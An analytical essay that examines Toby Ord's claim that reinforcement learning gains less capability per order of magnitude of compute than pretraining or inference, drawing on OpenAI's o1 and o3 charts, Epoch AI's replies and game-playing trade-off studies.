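# Does reinforcement learning buy less capability per order of magnitude of compute than pretraining?

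## Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference as three uses of compute

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a stage of language model training in which the model attempts tasks, an automatic check scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. It follows pretraining, an older method in which the model learns from a very large body of text. Since late 2024, developers such as OpenAI and DeepSeek have added large amounts of RL and let the resulting models reason at greater length before answering. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Toby Ord (2025) argues that a tenfold increase in RL compute improves a model far less than a tenfold increase in the compute used for pretraining or for answering. He argues that the early gains required little extra compute only because RL started from a tiny amount, which developers could multiply by ten several times before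 the total rose much.

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. To produce text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it and repeats. Compute is measured in FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. For a model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), running the network over one token, called a forward pass, takes about 2N FLOP, according to the explainer *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*. Training on one token takes about 6N FLOP because it adds a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change and uses twice as much compute as the forward pass.

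In pretraining, the developer produces a base model by adjusting the model's parameters to make the actual next token in existing text more probable. This lowers the prediction loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. By the 6N rule, pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP, which is also Ord's rough figure for pretraining the reasoning models he discusses.

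### One problem, sixteen attempts, one update

RL gives the base model problems to solve. Suppose one asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(7 − √(7 + x)) = x. This is a special case of a problem in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model. A researcher told Scientific American that almost all RL work on language models that year might have drawn on DeepSeek-R1 in some way (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, 2025). The answer is 2. A careless solver squares both sides twice, gets an equation with four roots, forgets that squaring can introduce false solutions, and adds all four roots to get 0.

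In the DeepSeek recipe, the model makes 16 separate attempts at each problem. In each attempt, or episode, the model writes out intermediate reasoning (a chain of thought) and then puts a final answer in a box. A simple rule gives a reward of 1 if the boxed answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise, without grading the reasoning. This is a verifiable reward. For programming problems, a set of test cases is used to check the answer instead. DeepSeek-AI also rewarded the correct layout of the answer, which the example leaves out.

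Say that 4 of the 16 attempts end in 2, so that the model's pass rate on this problem is about 25%. The next step turns rewards into "advantages", which measure how much better or worse an attempt did than its siblings:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The mean here is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. For each attempt, the training program calculates the direction in which to move the parameters to make that attempt's tokens more probable, and multiplies it by the advantage. It then averages the results over all the attempts and moves the parameters a small step in the resulting direction. This makes text like the four successes more likely and text like the twelve failures less likely. RL researchers call the model's rule for choosing tokens its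 policy, and this kind of step a policy-gradient update.

This version, Group Relative Policy Optimization, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It limits how far one update can move the model, and it gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If an attempt's algebra is correct until a slip in the last line, the update therefore lowers the probability of every token, including the correct ones. When all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the compute used for those attempts produces no update. *RePO* (2025) traces this problem to tasks that are too easy or too hard and to models whose attempts have become too similar.

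DeepSeek-AI ran this loop on 32 problems at a time for 10,400 steps, making about 5.3 million attempts in total. Each attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and up to 65,536 late in the run. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the share of problems solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Attempts also grew much longer, although longer attempts earned no extra reward. The trained model therefore used more compute per answer than the base model did, and the gain in accuracy combines the effects of training and longer reasoning.

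### Costs paid once and costs paid at every use

Inference compute is the compute used to produce an answer for a user, and it grows with the number of tokens in the answer. Developers do pretraining and RL once per model, so that compute is spread over every later use, while each answer requires new inference compute.

The 100-billion-parameter model above uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to generate an answer of 1,000 tokens. The developer can serve 50 billion such answers before inference has used as much compute as pretraining. If the model reasons for 30,000 tokens instead, inference reaches that point after 1.7 billion answers. Ord uses the same factor of 30 as an example of how much longer chains of thought became between a base model and an early reasoning model. He adds that a developer cannot spread this extra compute over more users, since each additional user adds to it.

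RL overlaps somewhat with inference, because the model has to write its attempts before anyone can score them. According to *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, writing them takes up most of the compute in RL. This writing still counts as training compute because the developer does it once.

Developers can also trade training costs against inference costs. For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that a smaller model trained on more data can match a larger model's performance and is cheaper to run. In an essay on reasoning models, it tentatively guesses that developers will keep spending roughly as much on training as on serving users. Whether a tenfold increase in training compute costs more than a tenfold increase in inference compute depends on how many people use the model, which a comparison per factor of ten leaves out.

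### Reading a chart with a logarithmic compute axis

Charts of these gains usually plot performance against compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies compute by ten, or one order of magnitude (OOM). A 100x increase is therefore two OOMs. OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, have this form. When the line on such a chart rises straight, each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much compute as the one before, even though the line looks like steady progress. In an earlier essay, *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025), Ord calls this pattern the usual signature of brute force but allows that refined methods can show it too.

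Two methods can differ on such a chart in slope, which is the gain per order of magnitude of compute, or in offset, which is a constant factor in compute that shifts the whole line sideways. The scores below are invented and have no upper limit.

| Compute | Reference method | Same slope, 10,000 times the compute | Half the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| 10 | 60 | 20 | 55 |
| 100 | 70 | 30 | 60 |
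| 1,000 | 80 | 40 | 65 |
| 10,000 | 90 | 50 | 70 |

The method with the offset scores far below the reference method at every budget in the table. It gains the same ten points per OOM, but always needs 10,000 times as much compute to reach a given score. The method with half the slope starts level with the reference method, but the multiple of compute it needs grows with the target score. It needs 10 times as much compute to reach 60, 100 times as much to reach 70 and 10,000 times as much to reach 90. The offset method catches up with it only at a budget of 100 million units, where both score 90.

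Ord's claim is about slope, meaning how much capability each tenfold increase in compute adds. Showing that RL is wasteful at a particular budget, for example because an episode yields few bits of feedback, does not settle the claim. The waste could be an offset, a constant factor of extra compute needed at every scale. That matters a good deal to whoever pays for the compute, but it does not change the slope.

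Ord draws the same distinction in his chart essay, using an example from game-playing programs. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the result, halves the exponent in the compute needed to search ahead, and this doubles the slope on a logarithmic compute axis. He rates that well above a constant saving. He also considers a curve's asymptote, the height at which it levels off, because a method that levels off at 40% of a benchmark is worse than one that levels off at 80%, whatever their slopes.

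### Capability depends on the measure

The table used a scale without limits, but accuracy on a benchmark, the share of problems a model solves, must stay between 0% and 100%. A curve of accuracy against the logarithm of compute therefore has to bend into an S. Ord finds that such curves are close to straight between about 20% and 80% and bend outside that range.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the S-shape a simple form, which they fitted to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

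score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α reflects how widely the benchmark's problems vary in difficulty. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. If each OOM of compute adds one unit to α(C − D), one OOM raises a score of 50% to 73%, but it raises 95% only to 98% and 2% only to 5%. Gains are small near 0% because almost every problem is still far too hard for the model, and small near 100% because few problems are left to solve. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-2 was much more capable than the first GPT, yet both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

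A slope in accuracy points therefore means little without the range over which it was measured. The slope also depends on the benchmark. If the problems are all about equally hard, α is large and the same improvement in the model produces a steeper slope. Two slopes are comparable when they come from the same benchmark and roughly the same part of the curve.

One fix is to use the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)) for an accuracy p. The steps from 50% to 73% and from 95% to 98% each add about one unit, so the S-shaped curve becomes a straight line. This works only where the formula fits. Guessing gives about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and faulty questions can keep a perfect model below 100%. Near either end, these effects dominate the log-odds.

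A composite index instead combines results from many benchmarks. One example is Ho and colleagues' C, which underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) reports that a capability measure extracted from several benchmarks rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, though model families differ in how efficiently they convert compute into capability. These measures assume that a few numbers, or a single number in Ho and colleagues' case, can represent everything a model does. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, and their residuals show Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

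Even with an agreed index, whether one method gains "half as much" as another depends on the units. Ho and colleagues convert C into a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate, by the formula exp(3.69C − 4.58). If one method adds 0.55 to C per OOM and another adds half of that, then after three OOMs the first has multiplied the time horizon by about 440 and the second by 21. Comparing the compute needed to reach the same level does not depend on the units. If one method needs six OOMs to get where another gets in three from the same start, that is true whether capability is measured in accuracy, log-odds, index points or hours.

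The comparison also depends on the choice of tasks, whatever units are used. RL works best on tasks whose answers are easy to check, as Epoch AI points out, and mathematics benchmarks consist of such tasks. In Tremlett and Ord (2026), *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord similarly thinks that recent benchmark progress has become less representative of what models can do elsewhere. Results on mathematics and code may therefore overstate how much capability RL adds in general.

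Pretraining's best-established scaling laws are for prediction loss, and by that measure pretraining also looks weak. Ord puts the exponent at about −0.05, so halving the loss takes about 20 doublings of compute, a factor of a million, and one OOM reduces it by about 11%. A small fall in loss can still accompany a large change in what a model can do. RL does not optimize prediction loss, and its scaling curves plot reward on held-out problems rather than loss on held-out text, as pretraining curves do. Comparing the two per OOM requires a measure that both improve, and in practice analysts have used benchmark scores.

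## The slope comparison drawn from OpenAI's training charts

Ord bases his comparison on the scores of OpenAI's reasoning models, mainly on the AIME, a mathematics competition. His central evidence is a pair of scatter plots in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1. Both show o1's accuracy in a single attempt against compute on a logarithmic scale. The left plot uses the compute for RL training, and the right plot uses the compute for reasoning during the test.

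Over the roughly two orders of magnitude of compute that each chart covers, Ord reads accuracy as rising from about 33% to 66% with RL compute and from roughly 20% to 80% with inference compute. The points in both charts lie close to a straight line, which he takes to be the middle of a longer S-curve. The RL line is about half as steep, so RL needs about twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% takes two orders of magnitude of inference compute, so it should take four of RL compute. He concludes that multiplying RL compute by 10,000 improves a model about as much as multiplying inference compute by 100.

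The same rule can be written for any increase:

RL multiple = (inference multiple)^k, where k = inference slope / RL slope

With k = 2, a tenfold increase in RL compute is worth √10 times as much inference compute, or about 3 times.

Multiplying RL compute by ten can cost a developer less than tripling the number of reasoning tokens. In Ord's example, a developer raises RL compute from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, which adds about 9% to the total cost of training. Getting the same gain from three times as many reasoning tokens would triple the cost of every answer. On those terms, a developer with many users should choose RL, even though its slope is half as steep.

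Evidence beyond the o1 plots also supports the inference half of the ratio. Ord finds a similar climb, from 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference compute, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, on another version of the AIME, and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles. He acknowledges that some combinations of model, method and benchmark level off below 80% or have a different slope, often a worse one.

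In OpenAI's figures for o1, taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised AIME accuracy from 74% to 83%. In log-odds, this is a gain of about 0.3 per order of magnitude of compute, compared with 1.4 for the inference plot and 0.7 for the RL plot. Voting therefore gained less per order of magnitude than RL did, at least near the top of o1's range. The ratio of 10,000 to 100 applies to RL and longer reasoning, and other ways of spending inference compute would give a different ratio.

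### Checks against o3 and GPT-5

OpenAI released a longer training curve in April 2025, in the launch video for o3, a successor to o1. Accuracy on a different version of the AIME rises from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of RL compute, three for o1 and one more for o3. Ord drew a line on the chart showing a climb from 20% to 80% over a 10,000x increase in compute, and the points roughly follow it.

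This chart is better evidence than the o1 plot in that it covers nearly the whole climb from 20% to 80%. The o1 plot covers only the middle and requires extrapolating from two OOMs to almost four. But this chart is not an independent test, because three of its four OOMs again come from training o1.

For his remaining checks, Ord compares finished models. If ten times as much RL is worth three times as much inference, a model with ten times the RL compute should match its predecessor's score with about a third of the reasoning tokens. OpenAI's chart puts o3 at ten times o1's training compute. On another OpenAI chart, of the two models' scores at several levels of reasoning, he measured a gap of about 3x between their curves. He found a similar gap between o3 and its successor GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

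### The arithmetic on two scales

The figure of 10,000 comes from rounding the ratio of the slopes to exactly one half. Without the rounding, the o1 plot gives 33 percentage points over two OOMs, or 16.5 points per OOM. A gain of 60 points then takes 60 / 16.5 = 3.64 OOMs, which is a factor of about 4,300.

This assumes that every percentage point between 20% and 80% is equally hard to gain. In log-odds, which allow for the S-shape, the o1 plot has a slope of 0.69 per OOM. Going from 20% to 80% is a gain of 2.77 in log-odds, so it takes 4.04 OOMs, or a factor of about 11,000. The same calculations for the o3 chart give factors of 7,400 and 4,500.

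| Chart | Accuracy | Increase in RL compute | RL multiple for 20% to 80%, in accuracy points | RL multiple for 20% to 80%, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 33% to 66% | 100x | 4,300x | 11,000x |
| o3 | 26% to 88% | 10,000x | 7,400x | 4,500x |

Changing the scale moves the two estimates in opposite directions. The o1 points lie in the steep middle of the S-curve, so a straight line through them underestimates the compute needed to reach 20% and 80%. The o3 points extend to 88%, where the curve has begun to flatten. The flattening makes a straight line through these points shallower, and using log-odds corrects for this.

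The four estimates are within a factor of three of one another, so the charts support a figure of several thousand to about ten thousand. The number 10,000 is near the top of that range and is accurate only as an order of magnitude. The estimates vary less for a single tenfold increase in RL compute, because small differences in slope compound over four OOMs. The value of k lies between 1.8 and 2.0, so a tenfold increase in RL compute is equivalent to using between 3.1 and 3.5 times as much inference compute.

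The four estimates also assume that the accuracies in the table are exact. If each end of the o1 line is off by three points, the true rise could be as large as 30% to 69% or as small as 36% to 63%. Measured in accuracy points, the climb from 20% to 80% would then take a factor of 1,200 or 28,000, respectively. The o3 chart is less sensitive because its line is longer, and the same errors give 3,400 and 19,000. Even the lowest of these figures is twelve times the factor of 100 needed for inference. Errors of this size could make the 10,000 estimate wrong by a factor of several, but they would not make the two slopes equal.

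### What the compute axes measure

OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the original o1 plots, so readers had to infer the range from the spacing of the tick marks. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord's November 2025 paper version of the essay, reproduces a copy of the plots that OpenAI had published with relative compute labels. The labels confirm that each axis covers a factor of 100. The absolute amounts of compute are still missing. They affect only the offset, not the slope, but they matter for working out what the next tenfold increase would cost.

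It is less clear what OpenAI counted as training compute. Epoch AI concludes in its essay on reasoning models that the axis of the o3 chart most likely measures only RL compute. The earliest version of o1 on that chart scores about 25% on the AIME with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, and a model with so little total compute, including pretraining, would probably be bad at such problems. The presenters explained nothing beyond what was on the chart, and Epoch AI notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company measures these models' training compute.

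This uncertainty could affect the slope estimate. If OpenAI included a fixed amount of compute in every point, such as an initial round of training on worked examples, it would make up a larger share of the total at the left end of the chart than at the right. RL compute itself would then have grown by more than 10,000x, and its slope would be shallower than it looks.

Another unknown is how long the model reasoned at each point on the training curve. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning grew longer during training. If o1's did too, and OpenAI let each version reason for as long as it had learned to, then part of the rise from 33% to 66% came from extra inference compute. In that case, RL would have gained less at a fixed reasoning length than the left plot suggests.

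This possibility also complicates the agreement between Ord's checks. The comparison of o1 with o3 roughly controls for inference, because it measures how much less inference o3 needs for the same score. If longer reasoning contributed to the training curve, the gap between the finished models should be smaller than the 3x that the curve predicts, unless o3 had other advantages. The two would match at 3x if OpenAI tested every version of o1 at the same reasoning length, but the match could also be a coincidence between two different quantities.

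### Models that differ in more than RL compute

In its written announcement of o3, OpenAI (2025) reported adding an order of magnitude "in both training compute and inference-time reasoning", so the step from o1 to o3 was not a controlled increase in RL compute. If the o3 points on the training chart include the longer reasoning, the chart does not isolate the effect of training. By Ord's inference slope, ten times as much reasoning adds about 1.4 to the log-odds, nearly twice the average gain per order of magnitude on the o3 chart.

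OpenAI also used RL to teach o3 when and how to use tools such as web search and a Python interpreter. The compute spent on tool use may have added little to AIME scores, in which case the chart understates how much RL compute could improve math performance. But if o3 had better training problems or a better algorithm than o1, some of its advantage came from those improvements, and the extra compute achieved less than the chart suggests. According to Epoch AI, most of the progress in reasoning models up to o3 may have come from innovations in data or algorithms.

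Another weakness is that Ord's essay interprets the measured gap between the finished models, o1 and o3, as a saving in tokens, whereas OpenAI headed the charts comparing them "Cost vs performance". A saving in cost is the same as a saving in tokens only if both models cost the same per token. Ord's later captions describe o3's curve as about 3x cheaper, which fits the heading better, but he was testing a prediction about inference compute.

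For GPT-5, even the RL budget is unknown. Ord writes that the 3x saving would fit "the expected pattern" of a further tenfold increase in RL compute, but OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for RL compute, so the tenfold increase is itself inferred from the pattern. With k = 2, a token saving of s corresponds to multiplying RL compute by s². A 2x saving would have fitted equally well with a fourfold increase, and a 5x saving with a 25-fold one. The comparison therefore does not support the ratio, though it could test it if OpenAI disclosed how much RL compute it used for GPT-5.

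The token saving also varies by test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) claims that GPT-5 outperforms o3 with 50% to 80% fewer output tokens, a saving of 2x to 5x, which is a range that includes Ord's figure. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports a saving of only 22% on SWE-bench Verified, with both models at high reasoning effort. GPT-5 scored 74.9% and o3 69.1%, so the saving at an equal score would be larger. OpenAI also gave GPT-5 a short extra prompt about verifying its solutions. The prompt had not helped o3.

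Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025), an independent test, found that GPT-5 at high effort, its highest setting, used more tokens than o3 to complete a set of eight evaluations (82 million versus 50 million). GPT-5 scored higher than o3 at that setting and close to it at medium effort. Ord attempted a comparison at equal scores, which is appropriate for his purpose, but the 3x figure depends on the benchmark and on where along the two curves one measures the gap.

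### One benchmark and one developer

Ord knew of no RL training curves from OpenAI for any benchmark other than the AIME. Each AIME exam has only 15 problems, so a single problem is worth almost seven percentage points. Averaging over many attempts removes much of the luck from each score, but the shape of the curve still depends on how difficulty varies among a few problems. Both o1 plots share this weakness equally, so it affects the ratio of their slopes less than it affects either slope.

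Results on other benchmarks suggest that RL's slope varies a good deal. OpenAI published scores for o1 and for o1-preview, an early version of the same model. The gain in log-odds makes them comparable:

| Benchmark | o1-preview | o1 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 44.6% | 74.4% | 1.28 |
| MATH | 85.5% | 94.8% | 1.13 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.3% | 77.3% | 0.22 |

On MATH, an easier set of mathematics problems, the gain in log-odds from o1-preview to o1 is nearly as large as on the AIME. On GPQA Diamond, it is about a sixth of the AIME gain. The 100% limit on scores does not explain this difference, since o1-preview started further from 100% on GPQA Diamond than on MATH. These figures do not give a slope, because OpenAI did not publish how much more RL o1 had received than o1-preview. If additional RL caused all three gains, however, a benchmark that improved with RL at the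 GPQA rate would need around 24 OOMs to climb from 20% to 80%, compared with about four for the AIME.

Longer reasoning may also help less on science questions than on competition mathematics. If both slopes fell by the same factor, RL would still need twice as many OOMs as inference for the same gain, but 10,000x more RL compute would no longer take a model from 20% to 80%. The o1 plots are not enough to confirm this or rule it out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* raises a similar question, since o1 scored only modestly on the ARC-AGI puzzles despite its large gains in mathematics.

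Ord extends the pattern to other leading developers because their base models and reasoning models are roughly as good as OpenAI's, which suggests to him that none of them gets notably better returns from RL. However, equal scores are weak evidence of equal returns, because developers can reach them with different amounts of RL. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used about 10^23 FLOP in the RL stage of Llama-Nemotron Ultra, and that DeepSeek used about six times as much for DeepSeek-R1. The two models have comparable benchmark scores. Nvidia had first trained its model on reasoning text written by DeepSeek-R1, which probably reduced the RL it needed. The same problem affects any attempt to infer a developer's RL slope from its finished models.

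### Epoch AI's objection and what it concedes

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) replies to Ord directly. It objects that his slopes come from a few points on axes without numbers, and that scaling trends often depend on details outsiders cannot see. It advises treating the 10,000x figure "with a grain of salt".

The labelled copy of the o1 plots resolves the objection about the axes for the slope. The objection about hidden details is harder to resolve, because OpenAI's charts do not show how the mix of training problems, the length of attempts or the algorithm changed between points, and a change in any of these could bend the curve.

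Epoch AI gives more weight to the argument that better algorithms can make the RL curve steeper, as they have in controlled experiments at much smaller scales. It also doubts that OpenAI tried very hard to use RL compute efficiently for o1 and o3, because RL was then a small part of the total training cost and the returns were good enough without much optimization. It thinks developers have probably steepened the curve since then, largely through better and more varied training tasks. If so, OpenAI's charts could be accurate for o1 and o3 but a poor guide to later models.

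One possible explanation of the shallow slope supports this. In the discussion of his essay, Ord pointed out that DeepSeek-R1's attempts lengthened roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Each step then uses more compute than the one before, and total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so a hundred times as much compute allows only ten times as many steps. If capability rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against compute is half what it would be with attempts of constant length. Ord offered this explanation tentatively and noted that it relies on some large assumptions. A commenter agreed with the calculation and suggested that developers could avoid the loss by controlling the length of attempts. If so, the halved slope would result from a choice of training method.

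Epoch AI nevertheless calls Ord's checks broadly consistent with his reading of the o1 plots. It also agrees that, for tasks a model can solve with more inference compute, adding inference often seems more efficient than adding RL. It suggests that he may have underestimated the returns to inference, because he mostly considers longer reasoning and leaves out methods such as choosing the best of several attempts.

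The concession covers only tasks that more inference can solve. Epoch AI holds that RL also lets models do tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference compute, including many of the software tasks used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. No inference multiple would match the effect of RL on those tasks, so the ratio of 10,000 to 100 does not apply to them.

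## From the slope comparison to a millionfold gap with pretraining

OpenAI's charts compare RL with inference but don't include pretraining, so Ord uses inference to link the two. He estimates how much inference compute has the same effect as a given increase in pretraining compute, then converts that inference compute into RL compute at the rate from the o1 plots.

Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 multiplied pretraining compute by about 100. Citing two earlier studies, Ord equates one such step with increasing inference compute about 1,000 times. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude of compute as inference for the same gain, so three orders of magnitude for inference become six for RL. Ord's educated guess is therefore that a gain the size of a GPT generation would take about 1,000,000 times as much RL compute.

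In general form:

RL multiple = (pretraining multiple)^(r × k)

Here r is the number of OOMs of inference worth one OOM of pretraining, and k, as before, is the number of OOMs of RL worth one OOM of inference. Ord's values are r = 1.5 and k = 2. One OOM of pretraining is then worth 1.5 OOMs of inference and 3 OOMs of RL, so RL's slope is a third of pretraining's. Small errors in r matter because it is in the exponent. For a 100x increase in pretraining, adding 0.1 to r multiplies the equivalent increase in RL compute by 2.5.

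### Jones's measurements in Hex

One of the two studies, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), trained about 200 agents to play Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The agents used AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and both outputs guide the search.

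A trained agent plays better if it searches more positions before each move, which takes more inference compute. Jones varied the search from 1 to 512 positions and rated the agents by Elo, a scale on which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. On a 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute let an agent reach the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the inference compute, until the search was down to a single position.

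A 10x increase in training is worth 15x as much inference, or 1.18 OOMs, so a 100x increase is worth 15², or 225x. This is well below the 1,000x that Ord cites the study for. With k = 2, the equivalent increase in RL is 225², or about 50,000x, which is a twentieth of Ord's millionfold figure.

A more basic problem with using this study is that the training Jones measured was itself RL. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that AlphaZero learns "solely from self play", so no agent had any pretraining. In Hex, ten times as much RL had the same effect as 15 times as much inference, whereas on OpenAI's charts it had the same effect as about three times as much inference.

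AlphaZero's version of RL is unusually informative, because the network learns to predict the search's move probabilities at every turn as well as the result of the game. Language model RL may never be as informative. But Jones's rate is evidence about pretraining only if all kinds of training trade off against inference at about the same rate, and in that case RL would have the same slope as pretraining.

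### Epoch AI's rates for search and repeated sampling

The other study does cover pretrained language models. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report for Epoch AI, looked at five techniques and gave three ranges:

- For most language tasks that do not need specific facts or very particular skills, 1 to 2 OOMs of extra inference can save about 1 OOM of training.
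- For tasks that involve sequential reasoning or split into easier subtasks, 2 to 3 OOMs can save about 2.
- For tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts, 5 to 6 OOMs can save 3 to 4. The evidence for this came only from programming and formal mathematics.

Ord's rate of 1,000x for 100x is the top of the second range. Using the bottom of that range, 100x for 100x, would reduce his figure of one million to 10,000.

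Part of the evidence comes from Villalobos and Atkinson, who reran Jones's Hex experiment and isolated the effect of search. Jones's trade-off had also included changes in network size. In the rerun, slightly more than 1.6 OOMs of search replaced 1 OOM of training among weak agents, while 1.1 OOMs of search replaced 1.6 OOMs of training among strong ones. So r fell from 1.6 to about 0.7 within Hex alone, and the trade-off disappeared as play approached perfection.

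For language models, they used published results from AlphaCode, a system that generates many candidate programs for a competition problem and selects some to submit. With ten submissions, 1.45 OOMs of extra sampling replaced 1 OOM of training. With unlimited submissions, their fitted curve implied much larger trades, but they had extended it over twice the range of the data and had low confidence in the result. They found too little data to estimate a rate for chain of thought, the form of inference in OpenAI's charts.

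A more recent analysis that includes reasoning models, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), groups models by training compute and averages the ten best scores at each token budget. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, one group needed 1.6 million tokens and the group with ten times the training compute needed 111,300. The paper reports a difference of 1.4 OOMs, but the ratio of those token counts is about 14, or 1.16 OOMs. Models with less training compute also tend to be smaller and so use less compute per token, which would make the difference in inference compute even smaller. The groups also differ in release dates and training methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training compute.

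### How the answer moves with the rate

Ord had earlier drawn a wider range from the same two studies. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he estimated that one OOM of inference is equivalent to 0.5 to 1 OOM of pretraining and suggested 0.7 as a rule of thumb, which makes r about 1.43. The table applies k = 2 to each rate.

| Source of the rate | r | Inference worth 100x training | RL worth 100x pretraining |
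|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, strong Hex agents | 0.69 | 24x | 560x |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, low end for language tasks | 1.00 | 100x | 10,000x |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from the token counts | 1.16 | 210x | 43,000x |
| Jones | 1.18 | 225x | 51,000x |
| Forethought, rule of thumb | 1.43 | 720x | 520,000x |
| Ord, RL essay | 1.50 | 1,000x | 1,000,000x |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, weak Hex agents | 1.60 | 1,600x | 2,500,000x |
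| Villalobos and Atkinson, high end for language tasks | 2.00 | 10,000x | 100,000,000x |

The answers span more than five orders of magnitude, and the millionfold gap is one of them. Uncertainty in k adds to the spread. If k is 1.8, the low end of the estimates from OpenAI's charts, Ord's own value of r gives a gap of 250,000x.

In the discussion of his essay, Ord used a lower figure, 100,000x, for the RL equivalent of a 100x increase in pretraining. One commenter guessed that the exponent would be between 1.5 and 2 instead of 3, which would lower the figure to between 1,000x and 10,000x. The commenter reasoned partly that developers had found it cheaper to increase RL compute than to collect more training problems, and that the slope should improve once they increased both. Ord kept the 1,000,000x figure in the November 2025 paper.

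The direction of the gap is more certain than its size. With k = 2, RL matches pretraining's slope only if r is 0.5, meaning that a 100x increase in pretraining has the same effect as only a 10x increase in inference. Every rate in the table is higher, so RL's slope is shallower than pretraining's if OpenAI's charts give the right k.

### Chaining rates from different systems

Multiplying r by k assumes "inference" means the same thing in both. In the studies behind r, it mostly means searching more positions or sampling more programs, while in k it means reasoning for longer. The returns can be very different. For example, voting among o1's answers gained far less per OOM than longer reasoning did. If longer reasoning is generally the better use of compute, fewer OOMs of it would match a step of pretraining, and r would be lower than the sampling results suggest.

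The two values also come from different tasks, k from competition mathematics and r from programming problems. Epoch AI finds that models without reasoning training have improved fairly slowly on competition mathematics, so an OOM of pretraining may be worth less there than in programming, and the gap with RL may be narrower. The gap could be much wider on questions that depend on obscure facts, because a model that never learned a fact usually cannot recover it by thinking for longer. Villalobos and Atkinson exclude such tasks from their general range.

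Even for one pair of models, the returns to inference depend on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two models that OpenAI released together. The larger model had nine times the training compute of the smaller one. It gained about five times as much per additional token on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, so a single value of r cannot describe both benchmarks.

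The calculation also extends each rate beyond its measured range. It needs three OOMs of inference and six of RL, but the o1 inference plot covers two and the o3 training chart covers four. Villalobos and Atkinson expected most trades to stop working after one or two OOMs, and did not expect even combined techniques to go beyond three or four. They thought that on some tasks extra inference might let a model match one trained with 100 times the compute, so Ord's first conversion is at the edge of what they considered possible.

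Beyond that edge, scores stop rising however many tokens the model uses. Ruiloba Portilla found such plateaus among models from every release period examined. If a larger pretraining run can score above the plateau, no amount of inference compute can match it, and Ord's method cannot produce an RL equivalent either. In the essay for Forethought, Ord had warned about plateaus and about relying too much on his rule of thumb.

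### A ninefold gain from the first reasoning training

An estimate from August 2025 seems at first to contradict all this. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining GPT-4o, the likely predecessor of o1, would have needed to match o1 without any reasoning training. They fitted an S-curve to the benchmark scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reaches the score of o1-high (o1 at its high reasoning setting), and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, they got about 9x.

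OpenAI probably added less than 20% to GPT-4o's training compute to get this gain. Ho and Berg found similar results for Anthropic's Claude models, with a central estimate of about 10x and a range from 1x to 100x. They call the estimates highly uncertain, partly because they had few models to fit and had to guess which model each reasoning model came from. The gains also vary by task, and about 10% of the benchmarks they checked showed essentially no improvement from reasoning.

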